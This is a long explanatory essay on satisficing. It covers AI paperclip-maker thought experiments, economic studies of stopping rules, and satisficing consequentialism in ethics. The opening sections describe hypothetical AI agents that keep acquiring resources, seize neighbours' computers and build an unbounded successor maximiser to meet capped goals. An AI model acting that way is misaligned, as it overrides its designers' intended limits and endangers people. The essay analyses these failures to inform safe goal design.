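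Asking for exactly one million paperclips stops the extra production, because a surplus would now count as failure. The AI can still recount its paperclips, like the capped agent in Armstrong's story, and inspect each one repeatedly for defects. It can also turn matter into computing equipment in case better thinking reveals a mistake. A wider target, such as anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000, doesn't prevent this, because the AI can never be sure that it has hit the range. Bostrom therefore treats this kind of satisficer, whose goal itself has a satisfactory range, as another maximiser that may never stop.

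The same happens with the six plans. If plans get credit only for making exactly ten paperclips, Delegate's score falls to zero because it makes far too many, and Inspect has the highest score, 0.999.

Some arithmetic shows why there is no natural place to stop. Suppose that the button leaves a 0.1 chance of failure, and that each round of checking and repair halves whatever chance remains. After n rounds the capped utility is

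E[min(u, 9)] = 9 × (1 − 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ).

After n rounds, the next one adds 0.45 × 2⁻ⁿ. This is about 0.0004 after ten rounds and 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ after a hundred, but it is never zero. If the agent can always run another round, no number of rounds is best, because one more would be better. In a finite world, the agent would stop when it ran out of resources or could find nothing else that helped.

Counting raises the agent's expected utility because the agent can make more paperclips when it finds fewer than nine. If it could only count the paperclips and do nothing about a shortage, counting would change its beliefs but not, on average, the number of paperclips.

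The argument also assumes that further action helps more than it hurts. Another inspection might bend some of the paperclips, and seizing the neighbours' computers might provoke them to destroy all the paperclips. If every further action made failure more likely, halting would be the best plan. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that the AI would "quite possibly" always expect more from continuing. But a very capable agent has many options, and a single action with a tiny net benefit is enough to keep it going.

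A deadline would help in some cases. If the goal is to have ten paperclips on the desk at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can affect whether it succeeds, though it may still do alarming things before that. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to this part of the book for an online reading group, notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive. It also lists a question for further research: whether there are better ways to ask for ten paperclips without the agent devoting the universe to slightly better odds of success.

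Another option is to penalise the agent's own effort. If each unit of effort subtracts 0.002 from the capped utility, Inspect drops from 8.991 to 8.891 and Button from 8.1 to 8.094, which leaves Delegate highest at 8.908. Any penalty above about 0.00165 per unit ends the endless inspections, but the agent then chooses Delegate, which leaves a maximiser that somebody else has to stop. When Bostrom listed the exceptions to his argument, he meant a different penalty, on plans with excessively wide-ranging effects on the world.

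### A threshold for the chance of success

Bostrom's other version of satisficing keeps the same goal but changes how the AI chooses a plan. The AI stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with more than, say, a 95% chance of success. It gains nothing by raising that chance from 95% to 99%, so the argument about endless checking doesn't apply.

He objects that nothing guarantees the AI will choose a sensible plan. The first plan it considers might be the one that maximizes the chance of success. That chance would exceed 95%, so the AI would adopt the plan and build the same vast infrastructure as before.

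This objection is weaker than the one about capped utility, because it concerns only what the AI might do. The capped maximiser has a positive reason to prefer more checking, whereas the AI with the 95% rule might just as easily think of the single factory first. But the 95% rule also excludes Button, the plan everyone wanted, because Button succeeds only nine times in ten. A demand for reliability that sounds modest therefore leaves only Inspect and Delegate.

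Lowering the requirement to at least 90% readmits Button and also admits Button-plus, while Inspect and Delegate still pass. Lottery falls far short. A threshold for the chance of success therefore handles improbable jackpots much better than a threshold for expected utility does, but it doesn't determine which of the other four plans to choose.

Raising the requirement to 100% gives Simon's 1955 procedure, which accepted an alternative only if all its possible outcomes were satisfactory. None of the six plans meets that standard. None meets E[min(u, 9)] ≥ 9 either, because capped utility can average nine only if it is nine in every outcome with nonzero probability. A machine will never be completely certain of anything about the physical world, so it would need some way to adjust its aspirations, as Simon's chooser does.

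### Least effort and least change

In the informal picture, a satisficer does the minimum. One can express this by having the agent choose, among the plans with E[u] ≥ 9, the one that takes the least of its own effort. The plan Nothing takes no effort, but it doesn't reach the threshold. Of the plans that do, Delegate takes 1 unit, Lottery 2, Button 3, Button-plus 4 and Inspect 50, so the agent chooses Delegate and builds a maximiser.

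This result depends on the invented effort scores. If building a maximiser took a lot of effort, the rule would choose something else, but Armstrong worried in 2011 that it might be easy for an agent that can already modify itself. The rule measures only the agent's effort. When people say that a quiet worker does the minimum, they assume his effort is a fair guide to how much he disturbs everyone else. That assumption fails for an agent that can set other machines going, because it can cause a lot of disturbance with little effort of its own.

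A rule that minimises change to the world instead of effort selects Button, which scores 1. Lottery scores 2, Inspect scores 20, and Delegate and Button-plus score a million each. This is the first rule in the comparison to select the plan the employee would have chosen, and no other plan ties with it. People associate satisficers with both low effort and little change to the world, but here minimising effort leads to a different plan from minimising change.

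This success is fragile, though, because Button only just reaches the threshold. If the button worked 89 times in 100, its expected utility would be 8.9, and Lottery would be the acceptable plan with the least change. The agent would also choose Lottery if a programmer mistakenly wrote "greater than 9" instead of "at least 9". Lottery would almost certainly produce no paperclips, but it would still satisfy the agent's rule.

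If the rule instead required a chance of success of at least 0.89, the agent would avoid Lottery and choose Button again. But if the button broke completely, only Inspect and Delegate would meet that requirement, and the agent would inspect. Like every rule with a fixed requirement, this one doesn't allow the agent to give up. The method also relies on a number for "change to the world", which can simply be written down in an invented example but otherwise has to be defined by somebody.

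### The order of the search

The most complete definition from the forum discussions, in the first comment under *Defining a limited satisficer*, uses a proposal sequence. The agent goes through solutions x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and stops at the first one for which u(x) ≥ u₀, where u(x) is a solution's score and u₀ is the threshold.

If the score is a plan's expected utility, this rule can select any of the five acceptable plans, depending on the order in which the agent considers them. In alphabetical order, the agent takes Button, the first plan it meets. In reverse alphabetical order, it rejects Nothing and then takes Lottery. Each acceptable plan comes before the other four in 144 of the 720 possible orders of the six plans. A real search program won't produce these orders equally often, so each acceptable plan need not have a one-in-five chance of being chosen. A rule that picks among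 the acceptable plans at random with equal chances is a separate design.

In extended versions, both the threshold and the next proposal can depend on the solutions the agent has already seen. The commenter called a satisficer "complete" if its sequence covers all possible solutions and "nonrepeating" if it considers each at most once. Completeness matters more, because an agent with an incomplete search might never propose an acceptable solution and so never choose one.

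As in the example of the curtains and the sun, a "well-behaved" satisficer considers solutions in ascending order of n(x), a measure of effort and harmful side effects. The commenter noted that this minimises n(x) among the solutions that pass the threshold, so the agent solves a second optimisation problem inside the first. To keep the ease that makes satisficing attractive, one would settle for an order in which n(x) generally rises, but not at every step.

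That measure has to combine two quantities, and the agent's choice depends on how they are weighted. Let n be own effort plus w times the change to the world. Button then scores 3 + w, Lottery 2 + 2w and Delegate 1 + 1,000,000w. Among the acceptable plans, Button has the lowest score if w is greater than 1, Lottery if w is between roughly one millionth and 1, and Delegate if w is below that range. Button and Lottery tie at 4 when w is 1. Asking for a satisficer that avoids both effort and harm therefore doesn't determine which of these three plans the agent should choose.

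Specifying the order in which a satisficer considers plans makes it well defined, but the agent has no tendency to choose a good plan unless someone has arranged the order to favor good plans. Six plans can be ordered by hand. But a capable planner generates its own proposals, so anyone who wants Button to come before Delegate has to build that order into the program that generates them.

### Stopping the search and stopping the work

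Philosophers have also defined satisficing by how a search ends. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, begins with a chooser who already has all the alternatives ranked. An optimiser takes one that ranks at least as high as any other, and a satisficer takes any that is satisfactory. Schmidtz found it hard to see the point of taking a worse one in that situation. Usually, though, people have to look for alternatives and judge them as they go, and then optimisers and satisficers differ in their stopping rules.

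In his example, a customer who wants a balanced and reasonably tasty meal walks along a cafeteria counter. If she is satisficing, she takes the first adequate meal. If she is optimising, she continues until she reaches the end or runs out of time, then takes the best meal she has seen.

It may look as if the satisficer is an optimiser who counts the cost of walking further. Schmidtz disagrees, because the two need different information. The cost-counting optimiser stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by how much she would gain from it, is less than the cost of looking:

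P(finding something better) × gain < cost of further search.

The satisficer can accept an option she knows is good enough without estimating what else might be on the counter.

The difference is very large in the paperclip example. Suppose the agent has found Button and thinks there is one chance in a million that further search will find Delegate. The expected gain from searching is about 10⁻⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹¹, or 990,000 paperclips. A cost-counting optimiser will keep searching unless the search costs more than that, whereas a satisficer that finds Button first stops there. A maximiser with search costs, which some people equate with a satisficer, could therefore behave much less quietly than one. If the optimiser's utility were capped at nine, the most it could gain over Button would be 0.9 of a paperclip, and even a small cost could end the search.

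Schmidtz also separates satisficing, which is a way of pursuing a goal, from moderation, which concerns how much someone wants. A person who will be satisfied only by becoming a millionaire before thirty can be a satisficer without being moderate. Similarly, an agent with a threshold of 10¹¹ expected paperclips is a satisficer by the first rule in the table, even though Delegate is the only plan it can accept. Much of what people like about satisficers in AI safety is moderation, which depends on where the threshold is set.

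Armstrong admits that he knows of no precise way to characterise "good enough", and observes that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations. He wanted the threshold to depend on facts such as how easy it is to get more of the good, much as people look at what is achievable before they decide what to ask for. If ease were the only consideration, an agent that discovered Delegate would conclude that paperclips are very easy to get and raise its threshold. He therefore also wanted the whole process, including the choice of threshold, to have a low impact.

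Stopping a search is also different from stopping work. Schmidtz's customer stops looking for a meal, and the agent with a proposal sequence stops looking for a plan. If the plan it has found is Inspect, it then carries out a plan that consists largely of endless checking. One commenter under the 2011 post used "satisficing" to describe an agent that maximises until it meets some criterion and then stops work. Bostrom's paperclip maker is dangerous because it doesn't stop working, and a rule that ends its planning early wouldn't necessarily make it stop.

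Schmidtz's defence of satisficing does not apply well to such a machine. He argues that satisficing is sensible when one pursuit competes with others for a person's time. A house hunter who takes the first suitable house can get back to her family and her career, so settling for less in one part of her life may improve her life as a whole. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no other pursuits. Its designers may have good reasons for making it settle, but those reasons are not part of its utility function.

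Some philosophers doubt that even people satisfice in the strict sense. *We Are Optimizers*, a critical review of the arguments that they do, reconstructs optimising to include satisficing as a means, so that an optimiser no longer has to perform the exhausting calculations that critics attribute to her. Schmidtz thought such reconstructions credit people with calculations they often don't make and intentions they often don't have. By his account, a customer who changes from one stopping rule to the other may choose the same meal, but for a different reason.

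## Whether choices alone can show that an agent is a satisficer

Someone who saw only the tray of Schmidtz's cafeteria customer couldn't tell which stopping rule she had followed. Watching her over many lunches, with different meals on offer, might reveal it. Economists have studied this problem as part of the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. In this theory, the observer knows each menu (the set of available options) and which option the agent chose.

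### A ranking that fits

Suppose an agent always considers three options in the order x, y, z, skipping any that are missing, and that only y and z are acceptable. It takes the first acceptable option it meets, or the last option on the menu if none is acceptable. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) includes this fallback in its definition of satisficing.

| Menu | What the agent does | Choice |
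|---|---|---|
| x, y | rejects x, accepts y | y |
| x, z | rejects x, accepts z | z |
| y, z | accepts y and never looks at z | y |
| x, y, z | rejects x, accepts y and never looks at z | y |

A maximiser that ranks y first, z second and x third makes the same four choices. The satisficer might get far more utility from z than from y, but its choices would never show this, because whenever y is available it stops before reaching z.

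The same thing happens with any number of options. Rubinstein and Salant show that removing an option the satisficer didn't take never changes its choice. If it took the first acceptable option, that option is still the first acceptable one on the shorter menu. If nothing was acceptable and it took the last option, that option is still the last. When the search order is fixed, choices with this property fit a single ranking. The ranking lists the acceptable options in search order, followed by the unacceptable ones in the reverse of that order.

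If the expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 9 considers the six plans in alphabetical order, then whichever plans are available, it chooses like a maximiser that ranks them Button, Button-plus, Delegate, Inspect, Lottery, Nothing. Button ranks above Delegate only because it comes first alphabetically; the agent's utility function puts Delegate far above Button. An observer who took the ranking for the agent's preferences would wrongly conclude that it would rather press a button than build a maximiser.

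If an agent takes y from a menu of y and z, but takes z when x is also available, it can't be a satisficer with a fixed order and threshold. It can't be a maximiser with a fixed ranking and no ties either. Under these assumptions, choices can show that an agent is inconsistent, but not that a consistent agent is a satisficer.

### When the search order may vary

If the agent may search in a different order each time, even the inconsistent choices are easy to explain as satisficing. Perhaps all three options are acceptable, and the agent came across y first on the smaller menu and z first on the larger one.

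Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, prove that this works for every possible record of choices, including random ones. If a customer takes tea on 30% of her visits and coffee on the other 70%, the explanation could be that she finds both acceptable and notices the tea first 30% of the time. Any choice she made would fit this explanation, so it can't be used to predict what she will choose on her next visit.

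They then give the idea some content by assuming that every option on a menu has at least some chance of being the first one the agent looks at. An acceptable option then has some chance of being chosen from any menu that contains it. They also assume that the agent is never indifferent between two options, and that it takes the best one available if it searches the whole menu and finds nothing acceptable.

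These assumptions rule out an agent that always takes a when a is available, but picks b and c equally often when a is not. The agent's choice between b and c is random, so both must be acceptable. If neither were acceptable, it would examine both and always take the better one. If only one were, it would always take that one. But an agent that finds b acceptable would sometimes look at b first and take it even when a is available, which this agent never does.

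An agent can pass this test without being a satisficer. Aguiar and colleagues note that a maximiser would behave the same way if it were indifferent only among its best options and chose between them at random. An agent that sometimes chooses each option on every menu also passes easily, because one can again call every option acceptable.

Observing the search order helps more. If y and z are both acceptable, a satisficer takes whichever it meets first, so reversing the order changes its choice. A maximiser that strictly prefers one of them would not change its choice. But a maximiser that is indifferent between y and z, and takes the first of its equally good options, would. Rubinstein and Salant prove that one can describe every satisficer as a maximiser that recognises only two grades of option, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. It takes the first satisfactory option, or the last unsatisfactory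 one if none is satisfactory.

To tell the two agents apart, the observer has to know whether the agent would have been better off with the option it passed over. That requires independent knowledge of what the options are worth to the agent.

### Recording the search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) made every option an amount of money, so they could safely assume that their subjects, students at New York University, preferred options worth more. To make the choice difficult, they wrote each amount as a sum in words, with either three or seven additions and subtractions. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 of these sums, and the average option was worth about $4.

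In the plain version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time, and 65% of the time in the hardest rounds, which had 40 long sums. These mistakes alone don't show that the students were satisficing, since they might have read every option and got the arithmetic wrong.

The main experiment therefore recorded provisional choices. Seventy-six students faced 1,066 menus between them. In each round, a student had two minutes to select an option and could change the selection at any time. A computer picked a random moment in that period, and if the round was one of the two that counted for payment, the student received the option selected at that moment. Students did not know the moment in advance, so they had an incentive to switch as soon as they found a better option.

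If people examine options one at a time and keep the best so far, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the one before. The selections of 68 of the 76 students followed this pattern more closely than those of at least 95% of simulated students who switched at random.

The researchers then used these 68 students to estimate a stopping threshold for each combination of menu size and sum length. A student should continue while holding an option below the threshold and stop once holding one above it. This rule matched about 86% of the observed decisions for short sums and 78% for long ones, whereas stopping at random would match 50%.

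These percentages slightly overstate the fit, because Caplin and colleagues measured it on the same decisions they had used to estimate the thresholds. Six of the 68 students followed the estimated thresholds less than half of the time. But everyone who faced the same kind of menu was assigned the same threshold, and a separate threshold for each person would probably have fit better.

Two other explanations fit the data less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a valuable option immediately would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. If they had read every option but miscalculated, errors large enough to explain their final choices would have made them switch to worse options more often than they did. Simulated students with such errors also missed the best of 40 long sums only 44% of the time, compared with 81% for the real students.

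The selections also showed that about 53% of the students searched mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and that these students were less likely to find the best option when it was further down.

The provisional choices an agent makes while searching can refute satisficing even when the observer doesn't know the full search order. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) work out exactly which records are compatible with a fixed threshold, and they give an example with three options. Offered x and y, an agent selects x and then switches to y. The switch shows that it prefers y to x, and the continued search shows that x is below its threshold. Offered x, y and z, the same agent finishes with x. A satisficer settles for an option below its threshold only after examining the whole menu, and by then it would have seen y and chosen it over x. The final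 choices alone, y from the smaller menu and x from the larger one, could have come from a satisficer that found both acceptable.

### A threshold or a calculation?

Having a stopping threshold doesn't prove that someone is a satisficer in Schmidtz's sense, because his cost-counting optimiser may have one too. Caplin and colleagues show that if examining an option has a fixed cost and the searcher knows how the values are distributed, weighing gain against cost in the plain task leads to a fixed threshold. At this threshold, the average gain from examining one more option equals the average cost. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of options, so a cost-counting optimiser should use the same one for long and short menus.

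In the plain task with short sums, the students' estimated threshold rose from $10.05 for menus of ten to $16.38 for menus of forty. Given the values used in the experiment, one more option is worth about 32 cents on average to someone whose best option so far is $10.05, but only about 6 cents to someone whose best is $16.38. A cost-counting optimiser who cared equally about every dollar would therefore set these thresholds only if the same kind of sum cost about five times as much to read on the short menu.

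The version with provisional choices gave another reason to doubt that the students were calculating the best policy. As time passed, it became more likely that the computer's random moment had already gone by, in which case further search was worthless. The best threshold therefore falls during the round, but the researchers found no good evidence that the students lowered theirs. They suggested that people may satisfice as a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed. Still, the students used lower thresholds for longer sums, as they should if those took more effort to read, so their thresholds responded to at least one of the things an optimiser would consider.

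An eye-tracking study also gave a mixed result. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) followed participants' gaze as they chose under time pressure from menus of different sizes, and concluded that the participants' stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

Web-browsing records also let researchers observe a search outside the laboratory. In a lecture, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions for these records. A satisficer should choose the last option it looked at, unless it has looked at all of them, and the value of the best option seen so far should predict whether it continues searching. A shopper who decides in advance to visit five sites and then buys from the best will often go back to an earlier one, which contradicts the first prediction. But an optimiser with search costs and a fixed threshold satisfies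 both predictions, so even a complete browsing history might not show why the shopper stopped.

Separate work by Salant makes the boundary between satisficing and maximising even less clear. He models a chooser as a simple machine and measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs to carry it out. He proves that the rules with the best trade-off between utility and simplicity are satisficing procedures in which the choice depends on what the chooser has already seen. An agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for complexity can therefore end up with a satisficing rule.

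### Fixing the threshold as well as the order

These tests also depend on how much the threshold may vary between menus. Suppose an observer knows that an agent searches in the order x, y, z, and that each option is worth more than the one before. The agent takes y from the menu of y and z, but takes z when x is also available. This is impossible with a fixed threshold, but if the threshold may change between menus, it could have been at y's value the first time and at z's value the second. When options improve in this way along the search, a movable threshold can explain any choice. The students' thresholds did vary with menu size and sum length, but the researchers used one threshold for all menus of the same kind, so the students' decisions could have contradicted the model.

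Knowing that an agent is a satisficer therefore lets us predict very little about its choices unless we also know its search order and its threshold. If we know both, along with the values of the options, we can make testable predictions. The alphabetical satisficer with a threshold of 9 should press the button even when Delegate is available, and should build the maximiser if somebody moves Delegate to the front of its list. A maximiser that ranked Button first would press the button in both cases, so we couldn't tell which of the two the agent was by watching it press the button a thousand times with the list in its usual order.

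## The same difficulty in ethics: satisficing consequentialism

Economists study satisficing to explain what people choose, but moral philosophers adopted it to say which choices are permissible. Consequentialist moral theories judge an act only by how good its consequences are. In the standard version, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have better consequences. In satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its consequences are good enough.

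### Why a moral theory might ask for less

The standard version of consequentialism is very demanding. Joe Slater (2023) points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that it makes it wrong to go to the cinema, buy a spare pair of shoes or have a drink at the pub, because the time or money could do more good elsewhere. Liam Murphy, quoted in Case's *Rethinking Demandingness*, writes that such demands "strike just about everyone as absurd". The main attraction of satisficing has been the hope that it would make consequentialism less demanding, though Case denies that it does.

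Michael Slote proposed the theory in his 1984 paper *Satisficing Consequentialism*. He thought moderation could be reasonable in itself. A person who has enough may turn down something better for herself, and her kindness to others can be moderate in the same way. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She offers them a free cabin, and stops reading the list of empty cabins when she finds one that suits them. Slote thought she acts rightly even if a better cabin was further down the list.

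Philip Pettit objected in a reply published the same year that someone who knowingly settles for a worse option has, by his own standards, a reason to take the better one and no reason to prefer the worse. The hotel manager can answer that reading the whole list takes time. But suppose the keys to two cabins are on her desk, and she knows the family would be happier in one of them. It is hard to see how moderation could justify giving them the key to the other.

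### Measures of good enough

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), Hurka distinguishes two senses of "good enough". An outcome may be above some absolute threshold of goodness, or it may be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley turns these and other readings into exact rules and argues that they permit an agent to make things turn out worse than they otherwise would for no reason, which he calls the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

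An invented case shows the problem. A lorry is carrying medicine to a village, where it will do 100 units of good if nobody interferes. A bystander can throw some of the boxes into a river, which would leave 90 units. He has nothing to gain by it. Each of the rules below always permits the act with the best consequences, and also permits some others:

| Measure | A less-than-best act is right if | Why the bystander may throw the boxes |
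|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | it produces at least n units of good | 90 units are enough if n is 90 |
| Share of the best | it produces at least 90% of the best available | 90 is 90% of 100 |
| Distance from the best | it falls short of the best by at most 10 units | 90 is 10 short of 100 |
| Each person's level | everyone ends up at or above a set level | the villagers may be well enough off without those boxes |
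| Situation beforehand | things were already good enough | the village may have been doing well before the lorry set out |

Changing the numbers doesn't help. Whatever n is, a lorry could carry more than n units of good, and the bystander may destroy the surplus. If the rule requires 99% of the best outcome, he may destroy only 1% of the good, but that is 10,000 units of a shipment of a million.

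Rogers (*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, 2010) thinks the last rule in the table rests on a misreading of Hurka. Hurka held that nobody has to improve a situation that is already reasonably good, which doesn't imply that anyone may make it worse. Rogers therefore considers a rule under which the situation after the act must be good enough and also no worse than before. This protects what the village already has, but not the medicine that hasn't arrived yet, because the village is still better off than before if only some of it gets through. Rogers gives a similar example in which a man called Smith eats a cookie, although leaving it alone would have given him the same pleasure and other people more.

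The best-known case of this kind comes from Tim Mulgan's *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001). Ten innocent people are on a runaway trolley heading for a cliff. An agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his body falls in front of it. Either act saves the ten, but shooting Bob kills him, so the net gain is nine lives, or 90% of the best result if every life counts equally.

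Maximising consequentialists also face cases in which their theory seems to justify murder, such as the surgeon who secretly kills one person and uses the organs to save five. As Slater observes, they can at least reply that the killing has the best consequences, and that our intuitions mislead us because murders usually have terrible ones. A satisficer who approves of shooting Bob can't give this reply, because using the sandbag would have been better by the satisficer's own standard.

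### Two choices with the same totals

Slater poses a dilemma for any function that classifies an act as good enough or not based on how good its consequences are. If the function rarely permits less than the best, the theory is nearly as demanding as maximizing consequentialism, and the reason for proposing it is gone. If the function often permits less than the best, it will also permit acts that seem abhorrent.

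Numbers make the dilemma exact for rules that depend only on total good. A nurse has just come home from work. If she goes back for a second shift, the total good will be 100 units, after subtracting her own exhaustion. If she goes to bed, it will be 90. The bystander's choice has the same totals, 100 for leaving the boxes of medicine alone and 90 for throwing them in the river. A rule that depends only on totals must therefore either permit both the nurse to go to bed and the bystander to destroy the medicine, or forbid both.

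The nurse's exhaustion is one item in the total of 100, but the total doesn't show whether the best act would have required a sacrifice from the agent. A bare threshold therefore doesn't distinguish a shortfall that spares the agent a sacrifice from a gratuitous one. The threshold of 9 expected paperclips has the same limitation, which is why Button and Button-plus both passed. The rules about each person's level and the earlier situation use more information than the totals, but neither involves comparing what the agent would have to give up under each option.

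### Making the agent's sacrifice count

The obvious repair is to permit less than the best only when the agent has a reason for it. Turri's 2005 reply to Mulgan, *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, argues that requiring the better outcome isn't too demanding when the agent can bring it about without appreciable personal sacrifice. Mulgan answered that such a view is not really consequentialism, because it defines obligations partly by the agent's sacrifice rather than only by features of outcomes. He was right that the repair brings in a second quantity, whether or not the view still counts as consequentialism.

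Bradley examined a version along these lines, which he credited to a conversation with Garrett Cullity. Roughly, an act that falls short of the best is right if it is good enough and every better alternative would be worse for the agent. The bystander gains nothing by throwing the boxes, so the rule forbids him to throw them. Bradley accepted that this rule forbids gratuitous prevention of goodness, but he rejected it because it permits people to prevent good for selfish reasons that don't justify doing so. If somebody offers the bystander a pound to throw the boxes, for example, not throwing them would leave him a pound worse off, so the rule lets him throw them. Rogers calls such an act an inappropriate prevention of goodness, since the agent has a reason but not a good enough one.

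Rogers revised the rule several times to exclude both faults. In his final version, an act that falls short of the best is right if it meets three conditions:

1. The situation after the act is worth at least n.
2. The situation after the act is worth at least as much as the situation before it.
3. Every better alternative would either leave the agent significantly worse off than before, or produce an outcome that is not appreciably better.

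Under this rule, the bystander may not throw the boxes even for a pound. If he refuses the money, he is as well off as he was before, and the village gains ten units. Rogers says the rule also forbids shooting Bob.

Whether an outcome is "appreciably better" depends on how much work it takes to bring about. In one of Rogers's examples, Trent is relaxing on a bench and would get a little extra pleasure from a candy bar. Rogers thinks walking to the snack stand and asking for one is enough trouble that the difference isn't appreciable, so Trent may stay where he is. He admits some readers will judge this differently and doesn't claim to have a precise method for comparing sacrifices.

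The third condition blocks the gratuitous acts. Even without the threshold n, the bystander wouldn't be permitted to throw the boxes, because a much better alternative would still require no sacrifice from him. The threshold makes a difference only when an act leaves things below n, and there it makes the theory stricter. Seth Lazar objects to this in *Accommodating Options*. If every available act leaves the situation below n, Rogers's rule requires the best one, so a person might have to give up her own life to save somebody who would be one unit of welfare better off than she would be. Lazar also complains that the theory doesn't explain where n comes from.

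His other objection is that the rule forbids some ordinary generosity. Suppose I can go on holiday to Fiji or pay for you to go to Belgium, and I would enjoy Fiji appreciably more than you would enjoy Belgium. Both holidays would leave things above n and better than before. Going to Fiji involves no sacrifice for me and produces the better outcome, so under the rule it would be wrong to send you to Belgium.

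### Limiting effort instead of the outcome

Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, a paper published in 2019, drops the threshold for outcomes. Morality sets a limit on how much willpower it can demand, which he calls the effort ceiling, X. Within that limit the agent must do as much good as possible. If she chooses to exert herself beyond it, she must do as much good as she can with whatever willpower she spends. Let G(A) be the good that act A produces and w(A) the willpower it takes. Then:

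A is permissible if and only if G(A) ≥ G(B) for every available act B with w(B) ≤ max(X, w(A)).

Under this rule, the nurse and the bystander have different obligations. If the ceiling is 5 units of willpower and a second shift would take 8, morality can't require the nurse to work it, so she may go to bed. The bystander can produce the best result without any effort, so he has to leave the boxes alone.

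Chappell measures the burden by willpower rather than by loss of welfare because he thinks the two can vary independently. Giving a large part of one's savings to charity is hard for someone who has never considered it. He imagines that the same person has set up the donation while sleepwalking, has grown used to the idea in a dream, and now only has to refrain from cancelling it. The loss of welfare is the same, but doing what morality requires takes much less effort. A lazy person may find it hard to get to the gym even though he will feel better as soon as he starts to exercise.

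The ceiling varies between people and over time. Chappell sets it at the willpower an agent must be prepared to exert to show adequate concern for others, and he takes the standard of adequate concern from a separate theory of when people deserve blame. A selfish person needs more effort to behave decently, so his ceiling is higher. If he later becomes kinder and needs only a quarter of the effort, his ceiling falls to a quarter of what it was. This lets Chappell answer the complaint that the threshold is arbitrary, but it makes "good enough" depend on an account of blame that consequentialism doesn't provide.

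The clause about effort beyond the ceiling handles a case Slater takes from Joe Horton. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both with the same injury. Most people would agree that you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so terrible. But if you are going to lose your arms anyway, you ought to save both children. A rule that required only as much good as you could do without effort would permit you to save only one, whereas Chappell's forbids it.

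Chappell's theory is a form of maximising under a limit. Suppose an agent chose among the six paperclip plans in this way, with a ceiling of 3 units on its own effort in place of the limit on willpower. It would have to choose Delegate, and so build the maximiser, because that plan takes only 1 unit of effort and has the highest expected utility. This result is less alarming in ethics, because G is supposed to include the good of everyone affected.

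The rule can also be strict in small matters. In Slater's example, a man takes his mother to his own favourite restaurant instead of hers, when he could have stayed at home. If both restaurants take the same effort and she would enjoy hers enough to make the total slightly higher, his choice is wrong under the rule. Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his view is that it may forbid people to spend willpower on training for a marathon or learning an instrument when the same willpower could do more good. He replies that a lifelong policy of never doing such things would take enormous willpower, but he calls this reply promising rather than decisive.

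### A little more effort for far more good

Slater gives a recipe for harder cases, in which the best option takes slightly more effort than a much worse one. With invented figures for the best option's effort, it looks like this:

| Option | Effort | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Middle option | 5 | 10 |
| Best option | 6 | 10,000 |

If morality can't demand any effort in this situation, X is 0 and Chappell's rule permits all three options. It permits the middle one because that is the best anyone can do with 5 units of effort, even though one more unit would do a thousand times as much good. In Slater's variation on Horton's case, saving the second child is very slightly harder because the rescuer also catches a cold from him. The rule then permits someone to lose both arms saving one child and leave the other. It would also permit the middle option if that option were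 a murder.

Chappell suggested that a context-dependent ceiling could avoid such verdicts. It can in Mulgan's original case, where anyone who wouldn't push the sandbag would deserve blame. But no ceiling gives the intuitive answer for the three options in the table. X must be at least 6 to forbid the middle option, but that brings the best option within the limit and makes doing nothing wrong as well. For the same reason, raising the ceiling in the version with the cold would oblige a person to give up both arms.

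One of several repairs Slater considers requires anyone who goes beyond the ceiling to do the most good possible at roughly the same level of effort. Suppose that giving £50 saves a child, every extra penny adds a tiny benefit, £100 saves two children, and a donor finds anything from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give. The rule then requires him to give £99, which is barely better than £50, but not the extra pound that would save a second child. If he has to apply the rule again from £99, he must give £100, and may have to keep giving more as long as a little more effort does more good, which would make the theory very demanding again.

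Another repair forbids an act beyond the ceiling only if similar effort would do significantly more good. If "significantly" means by a large proportion, Bob's death may not count as significant when there are a thousand people on the trolley. If it means by a fixed amount, such as one life, a generous donor may have to keep giving as long as a few more dollars would save another person, while a neighbour who gives only the minimum does nothing wrong.

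Slater thinks the most promising repair is to divide the extra good of the better act by the extra effort it takes, and to require that act when the ratio is high enough. He tests this rule on a woman who may do nothing, because she would lose her legs on the way to either the gun or the sandbag. She hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower than going to the gun, so the ratio is low and the rule lets her shoot him. Chappell's answer to malice is to raise the ceiling on required effort until the agent can overcome the malice, but a ceiling high enough to make her choose the sandbag would also oblige her to lose her legs.

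A defender could instead measure effort by how difficult a typical person would find the act. That handles Bob's case, but it gives up some of the reason for using willpower, which was to allow for how hard an act is for the person who has to do it. A defender could also accept Slater's verdicts and say that intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable. Slater thinks a consequentialist can say this, but that it weakens the case for satisficing, which people adopted because they trusted their intuitions about demandingness.

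### Permitting an act and performing one

Bradley's cases count against a moral theory even if nobody ever throws medicine into a river, because the theory wrongly implies that doing so would be right. With a machine such as Armstrong's button-pressing agent, however, the harm depends on which plan it carries out.

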